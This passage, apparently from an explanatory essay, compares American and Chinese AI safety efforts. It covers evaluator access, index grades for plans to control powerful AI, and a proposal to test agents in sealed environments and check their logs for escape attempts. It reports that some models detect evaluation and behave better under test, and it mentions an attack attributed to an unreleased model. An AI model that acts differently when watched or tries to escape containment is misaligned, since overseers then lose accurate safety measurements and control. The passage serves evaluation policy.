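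Models may also behave better during tests than in normal use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about a report by international experts, says some models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. If more capable models are better at this, the same test could overstate the safety of a leading American model more than that of a Chinese model several months behind.

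Concordia AI, which is outside the American government, evaluates models from both countries. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that in its evaluations for early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia works in China and presumably needs good relations with Chinese officials and developers, so it could be reluctant to single them out. But its summary describes a trend and doesn't rank governments.

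The index's reviewers gave every company a low grade for its plans to control very powerful AI. Three American-owned companies did best, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a D for Google DeepMind. Two other American companies got an F, as did Mistral and all the Chinese developers.

Evaluators could usefully compare agents from each country by giving them the same long tasks in the same sealed environment, then checking their logs for attempts to get out. They would have to include unreleased models, since the Hugging Face attack came mainly from one. CAISI can download a Chinese model once its developer publishes the weights, but it has no right to inspect the models DeepSeek is testing internally. Chinese evaluators can't inspect OpenAI's unreleased models either.
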